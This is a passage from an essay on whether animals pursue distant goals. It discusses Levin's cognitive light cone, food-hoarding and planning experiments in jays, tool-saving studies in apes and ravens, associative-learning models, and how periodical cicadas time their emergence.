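The biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells build and repair bodies, wants to compare the goals of very different systems without first deciding which of them have minds. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) proposes drawing a boundary around each system to enclose the most distant events, in space and time, that the system "can measure and attempts to regulate". Plotted with time on one axis and space on the other, the boundary resembles the light cones that physicists draw to show which events can affect one another, and Levin calls it a cognitive light cone.

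He uses "goal" as an engineer would, for a state that a feedback system works to bring about. The idea goes back to a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. As the forum post *The Teleological Mechanism* summarises it, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to attaining a goal.

Levin gives examples of animals whose goals reach progressively further in space and time. A tick has very little memory or ability to predict, and it senses and acts only on what is close by. A dog remembers more and can predict a little, but Levin thinks it probably can't operate with notions about next month or the next town. Humans can be troubled by the eventual death of the sun. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), including Levin, say it is probably impossible for a dog to care about something that will happen 100 miles away, two months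 from now. Neither paper supports this with an experiment on dogs.

### Whether a salmon outranks a dog

A Pacific salmon may swim more than a thousand miles to the stream it left years earlier, and a cicada's life cycle can take 17 years. If an animal's behaviour sets the boundary of its cone, the salmon's cone is larger than the dog's in both space and time. The cicada's cone is much longer in time but narrow in space, because the cicada spends nearly all its life under one patch of ground.

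Whether this follows depends on what it means to have a distant goal. The boundary could enclose every outcome an organism *pursues*, meaning every outcome its behaviour works towards despite disturbances, or only the outcomes it *represents*. The cicada may have a goal 17 years away if pursuit counts, but if only representation counts, it may have no goal beyond the root it is sucking on, and the dog's goals could extend much further.

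Doctor and colleagues write about goals in terms of both pursuit and representation. They write that you can judge an agent's sophistication from "what you actively spend energy on trying to achieve". They also compare intelligences by the scale of the goals that they can represent *and* work towards. The caption to their diagram, however, puts the boundary at the states that agents can "represent *or* work to change". A cicada that works towards its seventeenth year without representing it meets the "or" criterion but not the "and" criterion.

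Their chess example favours the view that goals require representation. A player could reach some positions through a series of legal moves but doesn't care about them, because the player can't read that far ahead. Similarly, a beginner who has memorised an opening may play a fourth move that prepares an attack on the twelfth, but the beginner does not yet care about that attack. An animal acting on an inherited programme looks very much like this beginner.

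Two of Levin's remarks from 2019 also make sense only if he means goals that the organism represents. He says that a fish, which would include a salmon, can meet the goal of survival because "it only sees a short time into the future". He also says that humans are the only known agents whose horizon extends beyond their own lifespan. But if pursuing an outcome without representing it were enough, salmon and cicadas would have such horizons too, because their eggs hatch after the parents have died.

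If Levin's measure is based on the goals an organism represents, it loses its main attraction, which is that it could compare a bacterium, a dog and a machine by what they do, whatever they are made of. Observers can see that a salmon corrects its course, but to find out what it represents they would need something like the devaluation test, which would be hard to run over a salmon's journey.

### Measuring and regulating

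The 2019 definition falls between the two because it requires an organism both to measure an event and to try to regulate it. This requirement is stricter than pursuit, but researchers can still investigate it from outside the organism.

| Animal | Outcome its behaviour works towards | What it can both measure and regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Cicada in its first year | Emerging with its neighbours in 13 or 17 years | Its feeding on the root beside it |
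| Ground squirrel in late summer | Living until spring and breeding | Its body weight now |
| Salmon on its way home | Spawning, and young that hatch after its death | Its course towards the home stream |

A young cicada has no access to the year in which it will emerge. It may count the years so far, in which case its cone would reach far into the past but hardly at all into the future. A count to 17 makes the cicada emerge at the right time, just as an egg timer rings at the right time. The cicada would be regulating its emergence in the seventeenth year only if it could notice that its count had gone wrong and make up the difference.

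The ground squirrel regulates its weight around a set point that rises before winter. But the coming winter does not affect how its body measures or corrects that weight, so a squirrel about to enter a warm laboratory would fatten in the same way.

Levin might answer that the rising set point is itself a prediction. He describes an evolutionary step from reacting to a disturbance to using memory to anticipate one, and he finds anticipation even in bacteria that compare present and past concentrations of a chemical. But those bacteria use their own recent past. A ground squirrel in its first summer has not yet lived through a winter, so any prediction in the squirrel must have come from earlier generations.

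The salmon comes closest to having a distant goal. Near its home river it can smell the water, compare the odour with the one it learned when young, and turn back if it has taken the wrong branch. It is measuring and regulating its position relative to the stream. Far out at sea it can't smell the stream, so the size of its cone depends on whether it can sense where it is in some other way, such as by the earth's magnetic field. If it can, its cone is wider than the one Doctor and colleagues give the dog, but it would still cover only the journey home and not the young that make the journey worthwhile.

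So the strict definition does not put the cicada above the dog, but it may still put the salmon above the dog. A salmon could be better than a dog at pursuing one distant place and worse at almost everything else. Ranking the salmon higher would be absurd only if the size of the cone were also supposed to measure how intelligent an animal is, or how much it cares.

### Goals and care

Doctor and colleagues suppose that an organism can have goals without picturing the future. They define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. The things an agent can care about are the states that can cause it stress and move it to act. Its care and intelligence grow with its goals. Doctor and colleagues also suggest that our moral duty towards any being should depend on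 how much care it can show, now or potentially, for the beings around it.

If evolved programmes count as goals, goals are no longer linked to care. A female salmon digs a nest in the gravel, lays her eggs and dies soon afterwards. If we measure care by the energy she spends, she cares about young she will never meet and about what happens after her death. We would then owe more to the salmon than to a dog that is upset when its owner cries, which Doctor and colleagues would be unlikely to accept.

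They have a better answer in their own definition of stress, which requires a discrepancy that affects the animal. The wrong odour can make a salmon turn round, and low weight can make a ground squirrel eat, but nothing about the seventeenth year disturbs a cicada in its third. Defined this way, care has a short horizon in most of these animals, and it can't be judged by the toll of their behaviour over a lifetime.

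This keeps the link by giving up the claim that an organism cares about whatever it spends energy on. It also leaves "concern" meaning very little. A gap between a squirrel's actual and target weight is enough for stress in the technical sense, but it does not show that anything matters to the squirrel, and a moral duty seems to depend on something mattering to it. Levin states in his 2019 paper that his account of goals does not explain why any function comes with experience.

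### A measure of search, and its critics

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a 2025 paper by Robert Chis-Ciure, a neuroscientist, and Levin, defines the light cone as the scale of the goal state that a system can "reliably achieve" despite obstacles and disturbances to its own parts. This definition favours pursuit, but it creates a new problem for the largest human goals, such as preventing the death of the sun, which nobody can reliably achieve. In the 2022 paper, a person who vows to help all beings throughout time and space acquires an infinite cone just by making the vow. Under the 2025 definition, the vow would add nothing to the cone until the person could keep it. The cone of a salmon that finds its stream would stay the same.

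The new paper is mainly about intelligence, which its authors measure by how much a system's way of searching saves over blind search:

*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

Here *τ*_blind is the expected cost of reaching the goal by moving at random, and *τ*_agent is the organism's expected cost. A *K* of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means its expected cost is ten times lower. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebae crawling towards a chemical and to flatworms regrowing their heads in a barium solution that had destroyed the original ones. They estimate that these organisms do between two hundred and a sextillion times better than chance, which is a *K* of about 2.3 to 21.

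As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a salmon's way home includes ten two-way forks, and a fish that ends up in the wrong stream starts again from the river mouth. A fish choosing at random would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, while one that can smell the right branch at every fork needs one. If every attempt takes the same effort, *K* = log₁₀ 1,024, or about 3.

The salmon would get the same score if it had a map of the whole river in its head, provided that the journey took the same effort. But Chis-Ciure and Levin also include a separate quantity, *H*, for the number of steps ahead a system considers. A fish that sniffs at each fork needs an *H* of only 1, even if its goal is ten forks away. A fish that planned the whole route would have an *H* of 10. This is more useful than a single light cone because it measures how far ahead the fish looks separately from how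 far away its goal is. The hard question is then how large *H* is, which is difficult to tell from the route alone.

Several critics doubt that talk of cognition belongs here. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams (2018) accuses researchers of stretching words such as "memory" and "decision". He thinks genuine cognition needs states that are about something, that present it in a particular way, and that can be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with the example of planarian flatworms, which regrow their heads after injury. A stable pattern of voltages in the worm's tissue determines how many heads will grow. Researchers can change this pattern without altering the genes, and the number of heads it specifies can differ from the number the worm has at the time.

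This is good evidence for a stored target, and better than the cicada's count, because changing the stored state changes the result. But turning a thermostat's dial also changes a target without changing the present temperature. The flatworm shows that a set point can specify something as complicated as a body, though not that the worm has the kind of representation Adams requires.

Carrie Figdor (2022) objects that these researchers attribute cognitive functions too freely, ignoring the lineages and bodily structures in which such functions evolved. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools help an observer predict and control it. By that standard, it can be right to treat a salmon as seeking its stream if doing so predicts what the fish will do after a detour. The comparison with the dog is then partly about which methods have worked on each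 animal, and less about how far ahead either one looks.

Loy and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found clear limits and some results that others could not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the review as a correction. This problem with the evidence matters for the bottom of Levin's scale but very little for salmon, which certainly learn.

### Whether a thermostat has goals

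If correcting a deviation is enough to have a goal, a thermostat has one. Many people take this as a sign that the definition is wrong.

Mayr could say that feedback was never his test, because he thought it only made a programmed process more precise. In an interview with Web of Stories, he also excluded stones falling to the floor and hot iron cooling to room temperature from goal-directed processes, since universal laws alone determine how they end up. But he wanted to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed, and Nagel pointed out that a clock runs just as automatically. It would also be hard for Mayr to deny that a thermostat with a programme is goal-directed.

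Levin accepts the conclusion. He thinks goals began with simple feedback loops, and minds developed from these by small steps. Doctor and colleagues think biologists should ask "what kind" of cognition a system has and "how much", rather than whether it is cognitive. On this view a thermostat has a goal, but a tiny one that concerns only the temperature of one room. People who find this ridiculous may be taking "goal" to mean "wish".

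The scale does need a lower limit, though, because saying that a salmon has goals is uninformative if a beam of light has them too. The blog post *Goals Go All the Way Down* (2025) reports Levin's view that any system capable of error is governed by norms, which would at least exclude a falling stone. The post itself goes further and treats aim and value as basic features of reality that evolution did not produce. Doctor and colleagues similarly attribute "nano-goals" to particles and say that a beam of light wants to reach its target by the most efficient path.

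The gradualist reply, that having goals is a matter of degree, still works well for the ordinary thermostat. Many real differences have no sharp boundary, and it does no harm to put a simple device near the bottom of a scale. The reply works less well for a thermostat with a calendar, set to heat the house on a date 17 years from now, with a battery for power cuts and a radio signal to correct its clock. This device would pursue a state 17 years away and overcome disturbances on the way, so it would rank far above a dog in how far ahead its goal lies. Yet the thermostat has hardly changed, and someone could add another century to the date by pressing a button.

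Levin's 2019 definition fits this thermostat better than the later descriptions in terms of spending energy or reliably achieving a goal. The thermostat measures the current date and temperature, and until the set date it regulates only its own clock. It stores that date, but no information about what the house will be like then or whether anyone will still be living there.

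## The view that some animals foresee, and the evidence from food hoarding

On the third view, some animals know something about what is coming and act on it. The main examples are jays, which hide food and return for it hours or months later. But animals can hoard without foresight, so evidence for this view has to be behaviour that simple hoarding would not produce.

### Storing food without foresight

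In 1963 the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt described red squirrels that he had raised in isolation, on liquid food, in cages with bare floors. They had never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he gave them nuts, they ate some and then began to bury others. A squirrel would carry a nut to a corner, scratch at the hard floor, put the nut down, push it with its snout and make the movements of covering it with earth. It completed the sequence even though the nut stayed in full view, just as the goose continues its egg-rolling movement after the egg has gone.

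The trigger for hoarding can be equally simple. In the 1960s the zoologist Illar Muul found that short days under artificial light made southern flying squirrels store nuts. Shettleworth, Hampton and Westwood (1995) found a similar effect of day length in black-capped chickadees, small North American birds that hide seeds. Artificial lighting can therefore start hoarding in a laboratory even when winter is not approaching.

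Hormones affect how much food animals hoard. Pravosudov (2003) gave mountain chickadees implants that kept the stress hormone corticosterone moderately raised for weeks, and the treated birds stored more food than untreated ones. Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness (2005) made Siberian hamsters hoard more by injecting them with ghrelin, a hormone that the stomach releases when it is empty.

Animals can inherit even a sensible choice of what to store. White oak acorns keep badly because they sprout in autumn, soon after they fall, while red oak acorns sprout in spring. Grey squirrels tend to eat white oak acorns at once and bury red oak acorns, as if planning around which will last. But Steele and colleagues (2006), in *The innate basis of food-hoarding decisions in grey squirrels*, found the same tendency in captive-raised squirrels that had no experience of acorns.

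### What a jay knows about its stores

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, whose two criteria for goal-directed action came up earlier, began by studying what jays remember. Western scrub-jays in California hide nuts and seeds as well as insects, which rot quickly in the heat. In an experiment that Zentall (2025) describes as a classic (*Episodic memory in animals?*), the jays first learned that wax worms, their favourite food, go bad and that peanuts do not, and then hid both in a tray. After four hours they searched mainly for worms, but after 124 hours they searched for worms much less. To do this, they had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. According to *Why might animals remember?*, the jays also revised their expectations when they found that a food had decayed at an unexpected rate.

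Remembering a store is different from anticipating what a search will produce. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) explains how Clayton and Dickinson adapted the devaluation test to test for anticipation. In each of two trays, a jay hid three peanuts on one side and three dog kibbles on the other. Three hours later it recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other. That should have left only kibbles in the first tray and only peanuts in the second. The experimenters then fed the jay one of the two foods as a powder, which it could eat but not hide. This reduces a bird's appetite for that food but leaves its appetite for other foods largely intact.

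Jays that had eaten powdered kibble now preferred peanuts. If they went by association alone, they should have searched the first tray, where they had encountered peanuts six times, three times when hiding them and three times when recovering them. They had encountered peanuts in the second tray only three times. But they had not yet recovered their peanuts from the second tray, and they searched there, on the correct side. The experimenters had already removed all the food, so smell could not have guided the jays.

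Young children can fail a simpler version of this task. In a study by Russell and Thompson (2003), children saw one experimenter put toys in two boxes and another take one toy out. Children under 20 months mostly chose the box that was now empty.

So a jay searching for food represents what it will find and cares what that food is worth, which makes the search goal-directed by Dickinson's criteria. But the search has a horizon of only a few seconds, and the jay acts on its current appetite. Hiding the food has a long horizon, yet jays that had eaten their fill of powdered peanuts hid fewer peanuts, just as they ate fewer. From this early evidence, Clayton and colleagues concluded that caching (hiding food to eat later) depends on how attractive the food is now.

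### Acting for a need that is not yet felt

A person who has just had lunch can still buy food for the next day's breakfast. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can set aside their present wants to provide for different future ones. On this view, other animals can act on their current hunger or thirst, and they can have inherited behaviour that serves a later need. Suddendorf and Corballis named the hypothesis in 1997 after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler.

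A test of the hypothesis has to make the animal's present need differ from its future need. Earlier experiments with jays did not do this for caching, because the birds were usually hungry both when they hid food and when they recovered it. Their present appetite alone may therefore explain why they hid the food.

Suddendorf and Corballis also asked for more than this, because they were interested in mental time travel. In *The evolution of foresight*, they argue that researchers must rule out chance, inherited tendencies, learned responses and general knowledge before crediting an animal with this ability. General knowledge here means something like knowing that a certain room never has breakfast in it, without imagining waking up hungry there.

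Cheng, Werning and Suddendorf (2016) divided the ability further in *Dissociating memory traces and scenario construction in mental time travel*. An animal might store a record of an episode, including the order of events, but be unable to use such records to build and compare scenarios of a remote future. On their account, the wax-worm experiment could show that jays have such records, even if only humans build such scenarios.

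The two demands are easy to confuse. A jay that used general knowledge to provide for tomorrow's hunger would represent a future goal and refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis without travelling mentally in time. The third view could therefore be true even if sceptics about mental time travel are right.

### The breakfast experiments

Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton published the best-known test in 2007. For six days, scrub-jays woke up alternately in two compartments. In one they got breakfast, and in the other they had to wait two hours for food. For the rest of each day they could eat freely. The food was powdered, so they could not cache it or learn from the results of caching. On the sixth evening, without warning, they got whole nuts and access to both compartments.

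If the jays expected to wake up hungry in the room without breakfast, they should have stored more food there, and they did. The eight birds put an average of about 16.3 items in that room and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on time perception and memory. If jays had no preference between the rooms, a difference at least that large would turn up in about one experiment in fifty. In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but each room always had a different food. The jays tended to store each food in the room where breakfast didn't include it.

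The birds were not hungry on the evening of the test, so hunger cannot explain why they preferred the room without breakfast. They also had only one opportunity to cache, which rules out learning from earlier caches. However, the experiment did not manipulate the birds' appetite for the particular food they hid.

Correia, Dickinson and Clayton did that in the same year. They fed jays one food until the birds no longer wanted it, then let them cache that food and another. Before the birds recovered their caches, they ate their fill of the second food, so a jay that had cached according to its appetite at the time would have a store it no longer wanted. On the first trial the jays cached this way. On the second and third trials they cached more of the food that they did not want at the time but would want at recovery. A comparison group, which ate the same food before caching and before recovery,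 had no reason to change.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the jays never came to prefer storing the food that would be more desirable later. The jays' choices had shifted towards that food, but a shift is weaker evidence than a preference because it can come from storing less of the food that had disappointed them.

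Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, tried to answer such criticisms with another species. The jays had to cache food for two later occasions when they would want different foods, and one of those future wants conflicted with what they wanted when caching. They cached appropriately for both occasions. This is harder to explain by a general change in how much they liked one food, because the same food was right for one occasion and wrong for the other.

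### Ways to pass without foresight

The birds in both appetite experiments improved after they had recovered some caches, so past experience alone could explain the improvement. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when a jay finds a peanut that it now wants, it remembers hiding that peanut there, and the pleasant result makes it more likely to do the same again. By the third trial it caches the right food because doing so worked before. The jay needs a good memory for this, since hours pass between caching and the reward, but it need not think about the next recovery while it is caching.

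This can't explain the breakfast experiments, in which the jays had no earlier caches to learn from. For those, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays might tend to put a food where they have not come across it before. This would be useful because it spreads each kind of food widely, so a thief that raids one place gets less. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. Under this hypothesis, called compensatory caching, the jays in the breakfast experiments stored food in the room where food had been missing, without anticipating the next morning.

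Neither alternative explains all the results, though the two together do. A defender of foresight can fairly point out that foresight explains them all by itself. But both alternatives rely on abilities that jays might well have anyway, and foresight is a substantial ability to add.

Amodio and colleagues, who included Clayton, designed a test that separated planning from compensation. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, and food was present every other day. For half the birds the pattern was this:

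| Compartment | Days visited | Food there? | Next visit if the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | Yes, no, yes | Day 10, no food |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | No, yes, no | Day 11, food |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | Yes, no, yes | Day 12, no food |

On the ninth day, the jays could cache in all three compartments. A bird that compensated for past shortages should have favoured compartment 2, where it had found food only once. A bird that planned should have favoured compartment 1, where it would next be without food, or perhaps 1 and 3.

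The six jays did neither. Three of them spread their nuts almost evenly, and one of these put nine, eight and eight nuts in the three compartments. A statistical comparison of nine possible explanations gave an even spread a probability of 72%, compensation 16% and planning 0.2%. An earlier version of the experiment, with two kinds of food, also favoured neither hypothesis. The birds' individual tastes best explained those results, although one of the six birds cached nothing and another cached only one item.

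This is weaker evidence against foresight than the 0.2% figure suggests. The jays had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle after only nine 15-minute visits, whereas the scrub-jays had spent two hours each morning in rooms that never changed. A jay might be able to foresee breakfast and still fail to work out this schedule. Amodio and colleagues say that, with six birds tested once each, they can exclude only very large effects.

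A closer replication of the original experiment is more troubling for the third view. *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (Martin, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used the scrub-jay procedure with another hoarding species. The Canada jays stored their food where there was usually food already, while the scrub-jays had done the opposite. The species may differ, and the study tested only six birds, but a small sample explains a missing effect more easily than a reversed one. Even if the reversal was chance, the scrub-jay result comes from eight birds and has not been replicated in another species.

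### A simulated jay that cannot plan

Needing two separate alternative explanations became less of a problem for the sceptics in 2023. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) tests a simulated jay on 28 published experiments. The simulated jay has a separate hunger level for each food, a memory of what it hid where and how long ago, and adjustable tendencies to cache each food in each place, but it cannot represent a future event.

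Two rules change the simulated jay's caching tendencies. Under the first, the tendency to cache in a place strengthens when the jay searches there and finds good food, and weakens when it finds nothing or rotten food. This rule has the same role as the mnemonic association hypothesis. Under the second, the tendency to cache a food in a place slowly grows while the jay is there and hungry for that food.

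The second rule is enough to reproduce the results of the breakfast experiments. After three hungry mornings in one room, the simulated jay is more inclined to cache there, and it does so when nuts appear in the evening. In the version with two foods, a bird that has had peanuts for breakfast stays hungry for kibble, so it becomes more inclined to cache kibble in that room. In both cases the bird provides for the next morning, but only its past hunger affects what it does.

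Brea and colleagues compared this model with one that does plan. Before caching, the planner searches its memory for similar occasions, replays what happened next and uses the result to decide, but it did no better. The model without planning reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests about half the time with as many simulated birds as the real experiments had, and 85 to 90% of the time with ten times as many. Many of the original experiments were therefore too small to give the same result reliably, even if the effect was real.

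Brea and colleagues adjusted their model's settings separately for each experiment. When they used one group of settings for all 28, the model could not capture how much the results differed between experiments. Their planner is also only one of many possible planners. They have shown that jays could get these results without foresight, much as the earlier model showed that selection could spread hoarding without foresight, but real jays may get them in a different way.

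The two explanations should predict different behaviour if a jay learned something new about tomorrow without being hungry or fed in either room. For example, it might see an experimenter put food in the room where it had never been given breakfast. A jay that plans should then stop storing food there, whereas the simulated jay would keep the tendency to store food there that had grown over three hungry mornings.

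### Saving tools and tokens

The dispute over jays is partly about the extent to which their caching is a specialised adaptation. Apes do not normally store tools overnight, so they might provide a clearer test of general foresight.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed such a test, which *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* traces to an Estonian tale. A girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. To pass the *spoon test*, an animal must take a tool in one place to use later in another, with nothing in front of it to prompt the choice.

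Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Later they could see the apparatus but not reach it, and suitable and unsuitable tools lay in the room. After a few minutes they had to move to a waiting room, and a keeper removed whatever they left behind. They returned an hour later and could get the reward only if they had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes took suitable tools more often than unsuitable ones, and two also succeeded after an overnight wait of about 14 hours.

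*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports a comparable study of five ravens. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to exchange a token with a person for food. Later, when neither the box nor the person was there, the experimenters offered them the stone or token among other objects. The ravens usually picked the useful one and used it when the opportunity came, even after 17 hours. They also tended to choose it over a small piece of food they could eat at once. Earlier exchange experiments, described in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, had already found that crows and ravens could wait several minutes for a better reward.

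Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected in the same year that the ravens had already received food many times for using these objects. The ravens may have picked the stone because they had come to value stones. Johan Lind made this objection precise in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), where he simulated both the ape study and the raven study.

Lind's model learns two things. One is the value *v* of responding to a stimulus *S* with a behaviour *B*. The other is the value *w* of the stimulus itself, which starts at zero and grows when something good follows. After each step, the values change as follows:

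Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = *α* [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = *α* [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *S*′ is whatever comes next, *u* is the value it has innately, as food does, and *α* is the speed of learning. Because the formula includes *w*(*S*′), value passes backwards along a chain. Food makes the open box valuable, and the open box makes the stone valuable. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

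A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the delay hardly matters. Suppose food is worth 10, *α* is 0.2, and food directly follows using the stone. After *n* rewarded trials the stone is worth 10(1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is 6.7 after five trials and 8.9 after ten. A raven choosing between this stone and a morsel worth 2 will usually take the stone. It learned the stone's value in training, when the box was present, and the equations have no term for whether the box returns in 15 minutes or 17 hours.

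In Lind's simulations, this kind of learning produced behaviour that met the usual definitions of flexible planning. Brea and colleagues likewise accept that reward learning without a model of the world can explain the tool experiments with apes and corvids, the bird family that includes crows, ravens and jays. As with the simulated jay, this doesn't show that the animals learned this way, but a devaluation test could help to decide whether they did. If a raven had seen the experimenters break the box for good, it should leave the stone if it had wanted it for the box, but it would still be attracted to the stone if the stone had a high stored value.

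### A test designed by both sides

Clayton and Suddendorf later worked together on a spoon test, and their team published its design before collecting the results. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle and colleagues showed each crow a baited apparatus. Five minutes later, in a different place, the crow could choose from five objects, including a piece of less attractive food and tools that had been useful for other apparatuses. Ten minutes after that, it got access to the apparatus. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen.

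A general liking for tools that have led to food would not produce this, since the crows passed over other tools that had also led to food. They had to choose according to which apparatus they had recently seen. Seeing an apparatus may have primed the crow to pick the matching tool, but even then the crow must have carried information about the apparatus for the five minutes until it chose. This is good evidence that the choice depended on something more specific than conditioned reinforcement, though only over a quarter of an hour.

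The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) calls the evidence for planning in animals highly controversial. It counts the crow experiment among the strongest evidence and faults the ape tool studies for lacking controls for simple association. Zentall's 2025 review is a little more favourable and finds some evidence of planning in animals.

Much of the newest experimental work is about memory. Researchers now try to ask an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. Zentall describes pigeons that learned to peck a red light if they had just received food and a green light if they had not. When the two lights later appeared without warning during a different task, the pigeons chose correctly over 66% of the time. This rose to over 80% when the food had come as a surprise. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through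 the incidental encoding* reports a similar ability in jays.

These results matter for foresight mainly because remembering the past and imagining the future seem linked in people. Some patients with amnesia who can't say what they did yesterday also can't say what they might do tomorrow, and children begin to answer both questions at about the age of four. If imagining the future depends on remembering particular events, animals with such memories have at least part of what foresight requires. But nobody has shown that the two abilities are linked in birds, and a pigeon can report whether it has just eaten without anticipating anything.

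### The urge to store and the choice of what to store

Scrub-jays' behaviour suggests that hoarding needs more than one explanation, though arguments about whether hoarders plan often treat it as a single behaviour with a single cause. Scrub-jays that have no suitable food will cache stones, which will never be useful to them. Clayton and colleagues take this as a sign of an innate and rather compulsive motivation to cache. Scrub-jays also go on caching when they never get anything back. By the standard of the devaluation test, then, whether a jay stores at all doesn't depend much on what it gains by storing.

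What jays store, and where, depends a good deal on experience. They cache less of a food if they have repeatedly found it spoiled. In one experiment, simulated later by Brea and colleagues, jays could cache worms in tray A while a cover blocked tray B. For four of the birds, the experimenters then moved the worms from A to B. After this had happened twice, these birds could use either tray and cached mainly in B. Four others, whose worms had stayed in place, went on preferring A, a difference that a fixed response to short days would not produce.

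So one bird can have an inherited urge to store and still choose flexibly what to store and where. Lasting changes in an outcome's value alter the choice but leave the urge largely unchanged. A changed choice doesn't by itself show foresight, because learning from past recoveries also changes what the bird stores and where. But since the urge can persist when the choice changes, the stones are not evidence against planning, just as the success of a particular cache doesn't show that the jay planned to have a store for the winter.

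When food will be available does not seem to affect the jays' caching. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that jays showed no preference for caching in trays that were returned to them sooner, though the delays ranged from seven minutes to 49 hours. The jays may have been indifferent to the delays, or they may not have represented them at all.

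The jay experiments also cover much shorter periods than those that made hoarding puzzling. The breakfast experiments involve one night, while a Clark's nutcracker may hide a seed in October and recover it up to nine months later. The nutcracker may remember very well where the seed is and choose hiding places partly by how earlier ones turned out, even if short days and an inherited urge explain why it stores food for winter at all. To show that it stores food for the winter in the sense the third view requires, an experimenter would have to give it good evidence in October that food will be plentiful until June, and find that it buries fewer seeds.

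## Whether cicadas and hibernating mammals store a future date

A nutcracker that has lived through several winters could in principle have learned something about the next one, but a periodical cicada emerges only once in its 13 or 17 years, so it cannot learn from an earlier emergence. It spends about 99.5% of its life underground as a nymph, the wingless juvenile form, sucking watery sap from tree roots. Ground squirrels fatten every summer, stop eating in autumn and hibernate until spring.

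Experiments on how cicadas and hibernating mammals keep time suggest that neither needs to store a future date, though both are so punctual that they might seem to. A stored date, like the hour set on an alarm clock, would at least be a state that stands for a future time.

### Counting the seasons of a tree

A nymph could keep time in at least three ways. It could have an internal clock that measures real time. It could add up warmth and mature after a fixed total of *degree days*, in which a warm day counts for more than a cool one. Or it could count years by changes in the root sap it feeds on, which happen each spring when the tree puts out leaves.

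Counting a host tree's seasonal cycles, measuring real time and adding up degree days all give cicadas much the same emergence date in nature. To separate these methods, Karban, Black and Weinbaum (2000), in *How 17-year cicadas keep track of time*, moved 15-year-old nymphs to the roots of trees that they made leaf twice in one year. The nymphs came up a year early, after 16 calendar years but 17 seasons of growth. Karban and colleagues concluded that cicadas count their host's seasonal cycles and do not measure real time or degree days, and University of Connecticut's *Climate and Periodical Cicadas* likewise describes a counter rather than a clock. Scientific American's *Periodical Cicadas Emerge Every 13 or 17 Years* also describes the experiment.

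The nymphs did not correct for the false season, although they should have if they were aiming for a particular year. In the wild, the same mistake would have made them emerge a year before most of their potential mates.

Near the end of the cycle, cicadas can keep to their schedule with far fewer external cues. In *Timing of 13-Year Periodical Cicada Emergence Determined 9 Months Before Emergence*, English, English and colleagues (2006) took 60 nymphs of a 13-year species from a site in Arkansas and kept them on soybean plants or cedar trees under constant light and temperature. Nine months later, in May 1998, 14 of the 60 emerged at the same time as their source population, as did seven of ten nymphs on a cedar at the original site.

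Most of the laboratory nymphs died, but apparently all the survivors emerged on time. The nymphs still had living plants to feed on, so English and colleagues left open whether the timing was wholly internal. The experiment suggests that something in the nymph had set the time of emergence at least nine months ahead. This is the best candidate for a stored future date in a cicada's life, but the date would be no further away than the next spring.

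### A check every four years

In 2004 the science writer Brian Hayes pointed out that 13 is three times four plus one, and 17 is four times four plus one. Sota (2022), in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas*, turned this into a hypothesis about how nymphs decide when to emerge. He assumes that a nymph inherits a growth rate, a critical weight that it must reach before it can become an adult, and a counter that runs from one to four and starts again. Whenever the counter reaches four, a developmental "gate" opens. The rule is:

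*At ages 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and so on, if the nymph's weight exceeds the critical weight, it emerges the next spring. Otherwise it goes on feeding until the next gate.*

Between gates, a nymph stays underground however heavy it is. The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers, giving weights as multiples of the hatching weight. In this example, the critical weight is 1,000 and each nymph grows by a constant percentage every year. Sota also assumes constant growth for simplicity.

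| Nymph | Growth per year | Weight at 8 | Weight at 12 | Weight at 16 | Weight at 20 | Emerges at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 110 | 1,157 | – | – | 13 |
| Typical | 60% | 43 | 281 | 1,845 | – | 17 |
| Slow | 50% | 26 | 130 | 657 | 3,325 | 21 |

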